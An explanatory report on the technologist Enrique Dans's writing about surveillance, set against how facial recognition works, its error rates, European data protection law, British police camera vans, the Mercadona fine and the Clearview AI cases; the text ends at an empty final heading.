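# Enrique Dans on facial recognition, surveillance and biometric AI

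## Who Enrique Dans is and what facial recognition does

Enrique Dans is a Spanish professor of innovation at IE Business School in Madrid who comments on technology. He has published an article almost every day since 2003 and often writes about surveillance by governments and companies. Facial recognition software measures a face to identify someone or confirm their identity. Phones use it to recognise their owners, and police forces use it to look for suspects. The European Union's 2024 AI Act bans some of its uses.

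### Career and outlets

In an interview for IE Business School's *Faculty Spotlight*, Dans describes himself as a marine biologist who enrolled at IE to prepare to build a fish farm and never left. He joined the teaching staff in September 1990, straight after his MBA there. He earned a doctorate in management from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2000, with a dissertation on how newspapers moved from paper to screen and what computing did for small and medium-sized firms. These dates come from the CV on his personal site.

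He opened that site in February 2003. It is in Spanish, with English versions of the articles on the blogging platform Medium, where he has written since 2013. He contributed to the US edition of Forbes from 2014 to 2021 and has written for Fast Company since 2025. He also has a weekly column in Invertia, the business section of the Spanish online newspaper El Español, on whose board he sat from 2015 to 2020. Before that he had a long-running column in the business daily Expansión. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, lists him as a senior fellow in its technology policy programme. His audience is large for an academic. In August 2025 he counted about 253,000 followers on X and more than ten thousand visits a day to the site.

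Most of this output is short opinion columns, usually reacting to that week's news. IE quotes him on his method: "My environment sparks my research". His academic papers deal with electronic commerce, online newspapers and the productivity of computing in small firms, and none has biometrics in its title. The columns are therefore good evidence of what Dans thinks but weak evidence of how well any particular camera system works. They do not set out a theory that defines surveillance and derives rules from the definition. Dans built up his position over two decades of reacting to events, so it may have gaps that mean nothing.

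Some other entries on his CV are relevant to weighing his views on this subject. He lists himself as a "Key Opinion Leader" at Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, and as a member of an advisory board on innovation for Spain's Ministry of Justice. He also wrote the epilogue to the Spanish edition of Rebecca MacKinnon's book on internet freedom (2012) and the preface to the Spanish edition of *Cypherpunks* (2013), in which Julian Assange and three co-authors argue for encryption as a defence against mass surveillance.

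### From a face to a match

In *Reconocimiento facial*, a note for the analysis centre of Spain's Guardia Civil police, Álvarez and Cánovas (2017) define facial recognition as the automatic processing of digital images of faces to identify people, verify who they are or sort them into categories. Identifying someone or verifying who they are requires four steps.

The first is detection, in which the software searches an image for regions that look like a face and discards the rest. Detection alone does not identify anyone. *Face Recognition*, an undated survey of privacy techniques, gives the example of video billboards that detect a face and choose an advertisement to suit the viewer's apparent age, sex or mood. A billboard that recognizes a returning visitor goes beyond detection, because it compares the visitor's face with one it stored earlier.

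Next the software makes a template. It straightens and scales the face, and a neural network then converts the picture into a list of numbers, typically a few hundred. Developers train the network on many photographs of the same people, adjusting it until two pictures of one person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. The individual numbers do not represent tangible features such as the length of a nose. In the 2024 talk *Por la cara*, Beltrán Pardo, head of the scientific area at the AEPD (the Spanish data protection authority), says that in many cases an attacker can work back from the template towards the face, far enough to create a risk, and lists the belief that templates are anonymous as a common misunderstanding.

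The third step is comparison. A common method treats two templates *a* and *b* as arrows and measures the angle between them:

$$s(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The score *s* is 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. Finally, the operator picks a threshold *t*, and the system reports a match whenever *s* is at least *t*.

The difficulty is in choosing the threshold *t*. Two photographs of the same person never give exactly the same template, because light, angle, age and face masks change the numbers. Some genuine pairs therefore score low, while some pairs of strangers, such as siblings, score high. The two ranges overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly. If the operator raises *t*, the system makes fewer false matches (alerts that mistake one person for another) but misses more of the people it should recognise. Lowering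 *t* does the opposite. A better algorithm reduces the overlap, but the operator still has to decide which error to tolerate.

### One face against one, a thousand or billions

The importance of an error rate depends on how many comparisons the system makes. Verification (1:1) checks a face against one claimed identity. Identification (1:N) compares a face with every face in a stored set to find out whose it is.

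Unlocking a phone is verification. The owner enrols once, the phone stores the template, and each later attempt compares it once with the face of someone who is holding the device and wants it to work. If the phone fails to recognise the owner, they try again or enter a PIN. Deception is the more serious worry. Beltrán Pardo describes attackers who show the sensor a photograph, a video or a three-dimensional mask, and others who enrol a picture blended from two faces so that the system accepts both people.

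Police can use a camera van for live identification. Officers load a watchlist, the set of faces they are looking for, and park by a busy street. The software detects each passing face, makes a template of it and compares it with every entry on the list within moments. If a score clears the threshold, an officer looks at the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person. Cotino Hueso, in *Sistemas de inteligencia artificial con reconocimiento facial y datos biométricos*, cites police in Wales who scanned crowds. The watchlist may be short, but the system has to measure the face of everyone who walks by to find the people on it.

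A search with a suspect's photograph is also identification, but it happens after the event. An investigator takes a still from a shop's camera, for example, and runs it against a database. INTERPOL's *Reconocimiento facial* (2025), a fact sheet, describes one such database, which has operated since late 2016 and holds facial images from most of the organisation's member countries. INTERPOL credits it with helping to identify thousands of people, including fugitives and missing persons. This kind of search starts from one face, and an examiner has time to study the candidates, but the database can grow almost without limit. The American firm Clearview AI advertises more than 70 billion images, according to the company profile in Biometric Update's *Clearview AI*.

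Invented but plausible error rates can illustrate the effect of that growth. Suppose that at a loose threshold the software wrongly matches one in 10,000 pairs of strangers and misses 2% of true matches, while at a strict threshold it wrongly matches one pair in a million and misses 10%. If 10,000 people pass a van with a watchlist of 1,000, the software makes ten million comparisons.

| Use | Comparisons | Expected false matches, loose threshold | Expected false matches, strict threshold |
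|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger tries to unlock a phone | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Camera van, one day | 10 million | 1,000 | 10 |
| One photograph against 70 billion images | 70 billion | 7 million | 70,000 |

The loose setting might do for a phone, but it would give the officers in the van more false alerts than they could handle. Even the strict setting is less reassuring than "one in a million" sounds. If ten people on the watchlist walk past, the software finds about nine of them and raises about ten false alerts, so more than half of its alerts point to the wrong person. With the same software and fewer wanted people in the street, an even larger share of the alerts would be wrong.

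At 70 billion images, neither setting is usable as it stands. The operator has to set the threshold much higher or show the investigator only the few best-scoring candidates. But a ranking always puts someone first, even if the suspect is not in the database. Biometric Update's *The promise and hazard of facial biometrics*, published in January 2020, said that false positives become more likely as a database grows, and that the technology is especially fallible with images of people of colour. A single average error rate, like the ones in the table, doesn't show that difference between groups.

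Beltrán Pardo asks what it means to be wrong about 5% of users when there are thousands or millions of them. With a million users, a system with that error rate would be wrong about 50,000 people.

### Why European law gives faces special protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, covers any recognisable image of a person. Ridaura Martínez (2025), in *Facial Recognition as a Security Tool*, notes that the AEPD has long counted video-surveillance images as personal data, and anyone who processes personal data needs one of the legal grounds in Article 6 of the regulation. For an ordinary photograph or recording, that is usually enough. Once software measures the face to identify someone, however, the result is biometric data, which belongs to a "special category" alongside health, religion and sexual orientation. The regulation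 singles out these data because their misuse can do particular damage to people's fundamental rights. People cannot change their face as they would a stolen password, they show it to every camera they pass, and one template can link records from places that nobody had connected before. Article 9 therefore prohibits processing such data unless a listed exception applies, such as explicit and freely given consent, a duty under employment law, someone's vital interests, or a substantial public interest with a basis in legislation. An organisation must also carry out an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk.

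Lawyers have disagreed about whether all this also applies to verification. Cotino Hueso reports that one-to-one checks such as phone unlocking did not count as specially protected until May 2022, when the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, seemed to change its view. In a 2024 talk, Beltrán Pardo put both uses in the special category. Zahinos González (2026), in *¿Pueden obligarte a utilizar tu huella o tu cara*, reported on 5 December that the AEPD had published a new guide on using fingerprints and faces to enter buildings, in which it asks organisations to judge each system by its purpose, design and safeguards.

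The van and the suspect's photograph mostly fall under different rules. Santisteban Galarza (2021), in *Reconocimiento facial y protección de datos*, explains that police use of the technology lies outside the GDPR. A separate 2016 directive governs it, and Spain put that directive into national law in 2021. Writing as a prosecutor, Freire Montero (2022) finds in *El reconocimiento facial como instrumento de investigación y prevención del delito* that the Spanish law provides a legal basis for facial recognition in criminal matters. Consent, the basis a company would try first, has little place here, since nobody can meaningfully agree to a scan by walking down a street.

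Dans has discussed specially protected data in connection with health. In an interview with the insurer MAPFRE during the Covid-19 pandemic, he argued that monitoring people through wearable devices would have revealed the outbreak in China while it was still local. He wanted "a kind of new social contract" to keep such data in the right hands. He therefore does not object to collecting sensitive data as such, but this does not establish what he would accept for faces, which strangers can record without the person wearing a device.

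### His columns on cameras and surveillance

Of the columns below, the closest to facial recognition is from February 2024. In it, Dans discussed a report that the London Underground was using algorithms to analyse images from its security cameras in real time. Such software can detect events on a platform without recognising anyone, so the column is about a related technology. Dans wrote about surveillance much more often in 2026, covering its use by software contractors, car makers, employers and social networks between April and July.

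| Date | Column (title in translation) | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | *The responsibility of whoever sells a product* | A spy camera for bathrooms, on sale at Amazon |
| January 2024 | *Fleximan and poetic justice* | An Italian vigilante who knocks down traffic cameras |
| February 2024 | *Surveillance cameras and algorithms* | Live analysis of London Underground cameras |
| February 2024 | *Watched from the sky* | Albedo, a satellite company |
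| April 2026 | *Colorado and the end of braking only for the radar* | Cameras that measure average speed |
| April 2026 | *Palantir: when software stops being a tool and becomes power* | The data-analysis company Palantir and its public rhetoric |
| May 2026 | *When your company turns your clicks into the raw material of your replacement* | Meta's recording of its employees' computer use |
| May 2026 | *The spying machine is not fixed by changing the button* | The business model of social networks |
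| May 2026 | *Is your car spying on you?* | Driving data that cars send to others |
| July 2026 | *The morals Meta forgot to install* | People who film strangers with Meta's smart glasses |

These ten articles are a selection from the more than eight thousand that Dans, who writes one a day, has published since 2003. The others may well include earlier or more direct pieces on the subject. Facial recognition does not appear in any of the ten titles, so applying their arguments to a police van or to Clearview AI is an inference from what he wrote about other ways of watching people.

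## Surveillance by the state: watching everyone in case someone is guilty

Dans set out his case against state surveillance in *Internet como Estado policial* ("The internet as a police state"), a column about phone and internet records that the newspaper El Mundo published on 11 April 2014. He welcomed a ruling from three days earlier, in which the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the EU's data retention directive. The column does not mention faces or cameras, but Dans gives separate reasons for his view, so one can ask which of them still hold when police scan a crowd.

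### The data retention ruling and the 2014 column

The 2006 directive made telephone and internet companies keep records of all their customers' communications for six months to two years, in case the police needed them. The records showed who had contacted whom, when and from where. The court objected that the directive covered practically everyone, including people without even a remote link to serious crime. It also objected that the directive did not require the police to get approval from a court or another independent body before consulting the records.

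El Mundo's summary above the column wrongly attributes the ruling to Strasbourg, the seat of the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body. Dans correctly names the Court of Justice, which sits in Luxembourg, but he makes two mistakes about the directive. He writes that companies had to record which pages people visited, but the directive excluded the information that users consulted online. This mistake makes the directive look more intrusive than it was, but his argument still holds, because a record of everyone's calls and emails is intrusive enough to support it. He also writes that Germany declared the directive unconstitutional in 2010, when the German Constitutional Court actually struck down the national law that put it into effect.

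Dans says that in an ordinary police investigation, someone takes a suspicion to a judge, who may order the police to watch the suspect or intercept their communications. This surveillance is exceptional and applies to people whom the police have good grounds to suspect. Under the directive, companies stored everybody's records "just in case". Dans compares this to having a police officer follow every citizen in the street at all hours and write down everything they do. He considers privacy, the secrecy of communications and freedom from unjustified surveillance fundamental rights, so for him the practice would be wrong even if it caught criminals.

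Dans also thinks data retention doesn't catch criminals. It produces a mass of information that is very hard to analyse and imposes costs on companies. Criminals who learn of it move to other channels, so the state ends up with files on people who have done nothing.

Dans argues that surveillance itself puts innocent people in danger, because someone may break into the stored data or analysts may misread it and produce false positives. This is his reply to people who say they do nothing wrong and so have nothing to fear, an argument the privacy scholar Daniel Solove calls "ubiquitous".

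He offers little evidence for his practical claims. He says that storing everyone's data "never" helped to solve crimes but gives no figures, and the Court of Justice accepted in the same ruling that retained data were a valuable tool for investigators. The courts gave more support to his objection of principle. Britain replaced its retention rules with an emergency law in 2014, and in July 2015 the High Court declared that law's first section contrary to European law, as the legal scholar Andrés Guadamuz reported.

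### Suspicion and the passer-by

In 2014 Dans argued that everyone would see such surveillance as absurd if it happened on the street. He wanted the internet to follow "the same laws and the same logic" as life outside it. Police have since begun a form of general checking on the street, using camera vans like the one in PA Training's *Facial recognition technology and the police*.

Britain has gone further with live facial recognition than most of Europe. According to a student blog at the University of Glasgow, it was used 32 times between 2020 and 2023 and 117 times in the first eight months of 2024. London's Metropolitan Police has since fixed cameras to lampposts and buildings in a shopping area of Croydon, in the south of the city. By March 2026, 13 police forces in England and Wales were using the technology. People can opt out only by avoiding the places where it is used.

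Dans's demand for suspicion applies here almost unchanged. Nearly all the people whose faces the police measure have given them no reason for suspicion. In Britain, deployments also lack a judge's approval, because a senior police officer authorises each one.

The police can answer that their watchlists are based on suspicion, but a watchlist only limits whom they are looking for, and Dans's rule concerns everyone under surveillance. When the Metropolitan Police began regular deployments, it promised to choose places where intelligence suggested that serious offenders would be, and to draw up a "bespoke" list each time, mostly of people wanted for serious and violent offences. Belshaw quotes the announcement with little sympathy in *To others we are not ourselves but a performer in their lives*. The practice it describes is narrower than the directive, under which companies kept records on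 a whole continent without any particular suspect in mind.

An officer on the beat who has memorised photographs of wanted men also looks at everyone, and hardly anybody thinks that this needs a judge's approval. The disagreement is over whether software is different. In a 2019 article quoted in Creative Good's *Facial recognition is already here*, the American academics Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger argue that it is, because a person can recognise only so many faces and software removes that limit. If they are right, the officer's glance is harmless largely because an officer can recognise so few people. Someone who thinks the glance is harmless in principle will see the van as a more efficient officer. Dans's column contains no argument against that view, because he was writing about records that companies kept.

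### When the software deletes the non-matches

British police forces also point out that their software immediately deletes the template of anyone who does not match the watchlist. This is a good answer to part of Dans's case. The officer in his comparison follows people and takes notes, whereas a van that deletes its templates scans the people it clears once, at one spot, and keeps no history of their movements. Deletion also leaves much less for a thief to steal, although the watchlist remains.

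It is a weaker answer to the demand for suspicion, since the software can clear a passer-by only after it has measured their face. The English courts considered this in a case that Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, brought against South Wales Police. Izquierdo Carrasco, in *La utilización policial de los sistemas de reconocimiento facial automático*, comments on the first judgment, of September 2019. The High Court held that capturing and processing someone's face interferes with their private life, even if only for a moment, but found for the police because it considered the interference lawful and proportionate. In 2020 the Court of Appeal reversed the decision on lawfulness, partly because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to place the cameras. Neither court required the police to suspect each passer-by, so Dans's standard is stricter than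 theirs.

A Spanish case supports the same conclusion, though it involved a company. The supermarket chain Mercadona installed facial recognition in 48 shops to detect people with convictions or restraining orders. According to JRMora's *Mercadona, I've stayed with your face*, the company said it deleted everything within 0.3 seconds if there was no match. The AEPD still fined it €2.52 million in July 2021. Hunton's *Spanish DPA Fines Supermarket Chain* notes that the system had captured every customer who came in, including children. The fine shows that quick deletion is not enough to make a scan lawful, but it does not settle what police may do, because they have legal powers that a supermarket lacks.

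Deletion is also easy to undo. It usually covers the template, but the ordinary video may stay on file for some weeks, and anyone who has it can run the software again. A force that now deletes non-matches could start keeping them without changing its cameras. Dans would have reason to ask for a law requiring deletion, since the directive he opposed made companies keep data they might otherwise have deleted.

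### Too much data, and criminals who go elsewhere

Two of the practical objections from 2014 are much weaker against live facial recognition. Retained phone records pile up until somebody searches them, whereas a live system sorts faces as they arrive, in under a second each. Officers see only the alerts, so nobody has to read through the movements of 50,000 shoppers.

The idea of an officer following every citizen sounds mad partly because no state could pay for so many officers. Cameras and software remove most of that expense but leave the intrusion. Dans's readers in 2014 could dismiss the idea as a fantasy, but that is harder for people in Croydon.

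Facial recognition is also harder to evade than data retention. A criminal who hears about data retention can change phones or use an encrypted service. Hartzog, in an article excerpted in Stanford CIS's *We Built an ‘Unbelievable’ (but Legal) Facial Recognition Machine*, observes that faces are difficult to hide and that cameras can capture them from far away. A wanted person can still wear a mask or avoid a street with known cameras, so the objection keeps some force. It is probably strongest against fixed cameras, because everyone soon learns where they are.

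Dans's remedy for online surveillance has no good equivalent outdoors. After Edward Snowden, a former contractor for US intelligence, revealed the scale of American and British monitoring in 2013, Dans called for new web protocols with anonymity as the default. A blog on the website of Telecinco, a Spanish television channel, reprinted the text as *Peligros serios*. Engineers can redesign a protocol so that it no longer reveals who is using it, but people in the street can be identified by their uncovered faces. The nearest thing to anonymity by default there would be a limit on what the cameras may do.

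### How many alerts are wrong

That leaves false positives, on which much of Dans's reply to "nothing to hide" depends. An invented example shows why they worried critics of the early systems. Suppose that 50,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are on the watchlist. The software detects 90% of those ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. (This rate is per passer-by, after comparison with the whole list, so it is not the same as an error rate per pair of faces.)

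$$10\times 0.9=9\qquad\qquad 49{,}990\times 0.001\approx 50$$

The police get 9 correct alerts and about 50 wrong ones. Roughly 85% of the alerts point to the wrong person because so few passers-by are wanted. The false-match rate would have to fall to about 0.018% for half the alerts to be correct.

Something similar happened in London, where 81% of the Metropolitan Police's identifications of "suspects" were wrong, according to a 2019 Sky report relayed by the Mexican digital rights group R3D. The force replied that it erred in about one case in a thousand. Both figures could be true, because the critics divided the errors by the number of alerts and the police divided them by the number of faces scanned.

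The figures have since improved greatly. In its 2025 annual report on live facial recognition, which covers the year to September, the Metropolitan Police counted 3,147,436 faces, 2,077 alerts, 10 false alerts and 962 arrests. The last column of the table scales these numbers to the size of the crowd in the example.

| | Invented example | Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | The same, per 50,000 faces |
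|---|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 50,000 | 3,147,436 | 50,000 |
| Alerts | 59 | 2,077 | 33 |
| False alerts | 50 | 10 | 0.16 |
| Share of alerts that were false | 85% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Arrests | – | 962 | 15 |

The false-alert rate per face is about 300 times lower than in the example. Better algorithms and a stricter threshold can each lower this rate. The police also encountered wanted people more often than the example assumes, at least one for every 1,500 or so faces. On these figures, an argument based on the large number of false alerts is out of date, at least for this force.

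The count of alerts leaves out wanted people whom the system missed because of its strict threshold. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. Ten cases are too few to measure a bias, but they are a reason to keep checking. Gikay (2026), who defends police use in a submission to the British government, mentions two independent audits of how equitably the technology works. He also argues that if the police had given in to campaigners, they would have lost years of experience in deploying it safely and more than 900 arrests in a single year. The arrest total alone does not show how many of those people the police would have caught without it.

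The false-alert rate also does not cover mistakes in the watchlist. In 2019, Buenos Aires began using 300 cameras to look for fugitives, and Cotino Hueso says the cameras generated 10 million queries. Police arrested Guillermo Federico Ibarrola, who was not a fugitive, and held him for almost six days. Someone had entered his details in the database instead of those of a man with a similar name. The software recognised him correctly, so an accuracy test would have counted his case as a success. This is closer to the danger Dans described in 2014, in which the state holds information about an innocent person and draws the wrong conclusion from it.

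His reply to "nothing to hide" is therefore weaker against a well-run camera van than against a large store of data, though it still has some force. If errors became rarer still, Dans would have to rely on his other reason, that people have a right not to be watched without cause. The London figures do not weaken that reason, since the police scanned about 3,300 faces for every arrest.

### What Dans has written about police use

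No text has been found in which Dans discusses police facial recognition, whether in Europe, the United States or China. There is currently no basis for saying that he has called for a ban, a moratorium or safeguards.

Some of Dans's recent writing touches on state surveillance indirectly. In *Privacidad en retirada* (2025), published in El Español on 24 December, he recalls an old comparison in which Americans distrust the state but accept that companies know everything about them, while Europeans tolerate the state's presence, "sometimes with resignation". His own 2014 column showed none of that tolerance. In April 2026 he wrote about Palantir, whose data-analysis software police and intelligence agencies use, and placed it among the companies that sell "a way of organising the world". He directs his criticism there at the contractor and its ideology.

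His column of the same month on speed cameras in Colorado is harder to reconcile with the earlier argument. Cameras that measure average speed must record every vehicle at two points, including those within the speed limit. Yet Dans opens by criticising motorists who treat speed limits as a game and brake only for the radar. If he approves of such cameras, he accepts some automatic checking of people nobody suspects, perhaps because a number plate reveals less than a face, or because driving already requires a licence. Either reason would limit the rule he laid down in 2014.

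Others have taken definite positions on police use. Hartzog and Selinger want to ban facial recognition altogether. San Francisco and then Somerville, Massachusetts, passed local bans in 2019. Cotino Hueso, who has since become president of the AEPD, reports that in 2021 a court halted a system in Cologne, and Italy's data protection authority rejected one that the Italian police wanted to use. In a June interview with El HuffPost, *Lorenzo Cotino (AEPD): 'No llegamos tan lejos como China o EEUU'* (2026), he predicts that facial recognition will come to public spaces in Spain and says that it needs guarantees. In Britain, where the government has been consulting on a new legal framework, the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) complains that the technology has already "proliferated across police forces".

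Taken literally, the 2014 column would put Dans closer to those who want a ban, at least on live scanning. If police may watch only people they have grounds to suspect, and only with a judge's approval, they cannot scan a shopping street, however few mistakes they make or however fast they delete the results. The same rule would let them search for a match to a known suspect's photograph once a judge had agreed, but it would matter which database they searched. A file of convicted offenders has some connection with suspicion, while a database of everyone's driving-licence photographs, kept in case one proves useful, is very close to what the Court of Justice annulled.

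## Surveillance by companies: consent, the market and Clearview AI

In 2014 Dans was much more relaxed about companies than about the state. Near the end of his column against data retention, he wrote that when companies keep data about their users, whatever people sign remains legal, even if they never read the contract and accept it with the words *I agree*, which he called "the biggest lie on the Net". He argued that users choose freely which services to use, and that if a company abuses its position, the market will respond and the law will "eventually" protect them. His one limit was that a company may not demand anything that breaks the law or endangers fundamental rights.

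Twelve years later he wanted to ban social networks for everyone. In his texts from the years between, he never says he changed his mind, but the reasons he gives change.

### From "I agree" to "fictitious" consent

*La despreciable práctica de escuchar las conversaciones ajenas*, a column published in El Español on 12 July 2023, is the earliest of these texts to break with the 2014 view. Dans writes that social networks began by connecting people who already knew each other. Their owners then found that they could run them like a television channel and sell the audience's attention. Finally, they combined what users told them, such as age and sex, with what they could infer from behaviour, and let advertisers target people individually. Terms of service that nobody read gave them permission.

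In 2014 Dans held that a contract was binding even if the user hadn't read it, unless it violated fundamental rights. By 2023 he applied that exception to most of what social networks do. He now calls clauses that waive privacy "of doubtful legality", because he considers privacy an inalienable right that people cannot sign away. He also argues that society never agreed to let companies collect everything about a person and sell it to the highest bidder.

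In 2014 Dans imagined a police officer following every citizen. In 2023 he makes nearly the same comparison, imagining people stationed around us who spy on us from the moment we get up. He concludes that there is no reason to allow online what we would not allow offline. He had already used this principle against the state, and the main change is that he now applies it to companies.

His reason is experience, "now that we know the consequences of that model well". He also saw lawmakers starting to act, with Massachusetts considering a ban on selling people's location data and the European Union questioning how Meta combined data from its different apps. That same week he complained to El Mundo that Meta can analyse a photograph of him in his living room to work out how well off he is (Durán, 2023, *Las redes sociales se declaran la guerra*). He would accept advertisements chosen by the newspaper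 he reads, but not ones based on a guess that he has cancer. Judging someone's income from their furniture is different from recognising their face, but both use software to extract information that the picture's owner did not mean to disclose.

The two columns are nine years apart, and it is uncertain when between them Dans changed his position. He was not early in doing so, since Suárez-Gonzalo (2018), in *Tus likes ¿tu voto?*, was already calling "notice and choice" insufficient after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had exploited the data of Facebook users. Under that model, a company describes what it will do and the user either accepts that or goes without.

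In February 2026, just after the Spanish government announced a ban on social networks for under-16s, Dans went further than before, telling Business Insider España that the ban fell short because most networks break the law by living off "constant spying on the individual". Six days later, in *¿Podría España prohibir redes sociales que basan su modelo de negocio*, Dans (2026) conceded that Spain cannot ban Instagram by decree, although "it would be fantastic". He wanted Spain to enforce the GDPR strictly, give its data protection authority real resources, challenge "fictitious consents" and manipulative screens, and make Brussels debate whether advertising based on surveillance should stay legal. He now treats the law as the main remedy, whereas in 2014 he had it coming in "eventually".

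### The argument of December 2025

*Privacidad en retirada* states the later view most fully. Dans starts with the televisions, voice assistants, connected cars and health apps that now collect data at home and on the road. Their makers rely on take-it-or-leave-it contracts that he calls unreadable and on privacy policies "designed not to be read".

Dans argues that more data give a company more concentrated power, a greater advantage over the people it knows about and more reason to abuse both. In his view, a company that knows too much can go beyond selling better to influencing and manipulating people, which threatens their autonomy and eventually the quality of democracy. He says Americans still believe that the market will correct this by itself, even though the empirical evidence shows "exactly the opposite".

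Dans does not cite any of that evidence. The first step is plausible without it, since a firm with more data can aim its advertising better, earn more and buy still more data. The second step needs more support than he gives it. He says manipulation is something "we see every day", but we can see a targeted message without knowing how many people it swayed.

The rest of the column contrasts the United States with Europe. He says American law treats personal data as an economic asset, and penalties come late and become a cost of doing business. He adds that the administration owes favours to companies that paid for its campaign. Europe treats privacy as a fundamental right. Dans admits that the GDPR "is not perfect" and that authorities apply it unevenly, but he values it as a clear political statement that personal data are not just another commodity. His 2014 column blamed the state, but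 here he presents it as trying to keep companies from accumulating too much power over information.

Dans draws this contrast a little too sharply. He finds an "almost total absence of public debate" in the United States, but in 2023 he had pointed to Massachusetts as a place where lawmakers were acting. William Echikson and Jensen Enterman, writing for CEPA, count eighteen American states with laws on facial recognition, although they too describe the American approach as "market first, regulation later".

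They also mention that Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition product, Rekognition, for a year in 2020 and later extended the suspension indefinitely under public pressure. This is roughly the market response Dans predicted in 2014. But Amazon earns its money elsewhere and has a reputation with shoppers to protect. A company that sells only facial recognition, mainly to the police, has much less reason to stop.

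Dans does not discuss facial recognition in the column, and none of his texts found for this report mentions Clearview AI, Mercadona or the iris-scanning project Worldcoin. Applying his arguments to these three is therefore an inference.

### Mercadona and the shopper who can go elsewhere

Mercadona switched on its facial recognition system on 2 July 2020, at first in 40 shops in Valencia, Zaragoza and Mallorca, according to ITPro's *Supermarket chain faces GDPR probe over facial recognition system*. JRMora reports that the software came from AnyVision, an Israeli company. The system's purpose was narrow, and easy to sympathise with because some of the people on the list had assaulted shop staff and a court had ordered them to stay away.

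Mercadona's shoppers did not sign anything, but those who disliked the cameras could have gone to another supermarket. Dans relied on this sort of free choice in 2014. Such a choice works only if customers notice the scan and understand it, and it was little use to employees, whom the cameras also captured, or to a child who came in with a parent. Nobody found out whether shoppers would have left, because the AEPD opened its inquiry four days after the launch.

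In February 2021 a Barcelona court refused to let Mercadona use facial recognition against two convicted thieves, ruling that it would protect the company's private interests and not the public interest. The AEPD fined Mercadona that July. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Mercadona S.A* entry lists seven articles of the GDPR that the company breached. Its most important failing was having no valid legal ground for processing biometric data. Others included collecting more data than necessary, telling customers too little and falling short on the impact assessment. Mercadona paid promptly, which reduced the fine by 20%, from €3.15 million to €2.52 million. OECD's *Mercadona Fined for Unlawful Use of Facial Recognition AI in Stores* (2021) records that the company removed the system.

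The case fits Dans's later views fairly well. An authority that could fine a company based in Spain stopped the practice within about a year, without shoppers having to organise a boycott.

Worldcoin is a harder case for anyone who relies on consent, because people actively gave it. *Investigadores de la UVa advierten del peligro de la app* (Sanz, 2024) describes hundreds of young people queuing in a Valladolid shopping centre to exchange an iris scan for cryptocurrency, days before the AEPD ordered the company to stop collecting data. But their consent is valid under the GDPR only if they gave it freely and knew what they were agreeing to.

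### How Clearview built its database

Clearview AI collects images of people's faces without asking for their consent. Its founders, Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz, hired engineers to write programs that visit websites and copy every face they find. The sites include news pages, university sites, Facebook, Instagram and the payment app Venmo. This is untargeted scraping, since the programs aren't looking for anyone in particular. Clearview then makes a template of each face, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

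A police officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, and the software returns the photographs that look most similar, each with a link to the page it came from. The links make the product valuable because a caption or profile often gives the person's name. The French authority, quoted by the security company Sophos, compares the service to a search engine and says that the vast majority of people in it do not know they are there.

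In September 2026 Clearview was testing an extension that, after matching a face, would compile something close to a dossier on the person. Lacsina, in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*, lists what it would gather: possible addresses, employers, aliases, associates and social media accounts.

### Fines without payment

In May 2021 privacy groups complained about Clearview AI to the authorities of five countries. According to Fortune (2021), they argued that the company had no lawful basis for collecting people's pictures, did not tell them it was doing so and used the pictures for a purpose they had never heard of. All five authorities found the practice unlawful, according to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*. The Netherlands later reached the same conclusion.

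| Country | Year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million fine |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million fine, which Clearview is contesting |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million fine |
| France | 2022 | €20 million fine, and €5.2 million more in 2023 for ignoring the order |
| Austria | 2023 | No fine; order to delete one complainant's data |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million fine, with up to €5 million more for continuing |

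Biometric Update estimates that the fines total roughly €100 million. As of autumn 2025, CyberInsider reported, Clearview had neither paid nor stopped processing European data, and had appealed only in Britain. After the Dutch decision, its chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, called the fine unlawful and "unenforceable" in a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database. He said the company has no office or customers in the Netherlands and no office anywhere in the EU. He has a point about enforcement, since a Dutch regulator cannot seize a bank account in New York and American courts do not generally collect fines for foreign governments.

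The Austrian outcome exposes a different weakness, the reliance on individual complaints. The authority ordered Clearview to delete one man's data and appoint a representative in the EU. IAPP's *Austria's DPA rules on Clearview AI's data processing* quotes a lawyer for noyb, the Viennese privacy group behind the complaint, as saying that the processing seemed to be illegal only if you complained. Someone must suspect that they are in the database before they can complain.

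After fines failed, noyb turned to criminal law, asking Austrian prosecutors on 28 October 2025 to investigate Clearview and its managers. CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* explains that Article 84 of the GDPR lets member states set further penalties, and that section 63 of Austria's data protection law makes some serious violations a crime. A conviction could mean prison, which would matter to executives who want to travel to Europe. PPC Land quotes Max Schrems, who leads noyb, as saying that "we even run cross-border criminal procedures for stolen bikes". The prosecutors have to decide whether to bring charges.

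In Britain the dispute is about whether European-style rules apply to Clearview at all. The rules cover a foreign company if it offers goods or services to people in the country or if its processing relates to monitoring their behaviour there. A tribunal sided with Clearview in 2023, but a higher one reversed that decision in October 2025, and a year later the company was still contesting the case. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that Clearview argues its technology does not monitor behaviour and warns that an order to delete data could end its business. The warning is believable, presumably because a photograph rarely shows where the person in it lives, so deleting British faces might mean deleting many others.

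American law has hurt Clearview more. After civil liberties groups sued under an Illinois law on biometric data, the company agreed in 2022 to stop selling its database to most private businesses nationwide. In March 2025, a judge approved the settlement of a separate class action. Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, so it gave the plaintiffs a 23% stake, which means they gain if the company does well.

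### Public pictures and solved crimes

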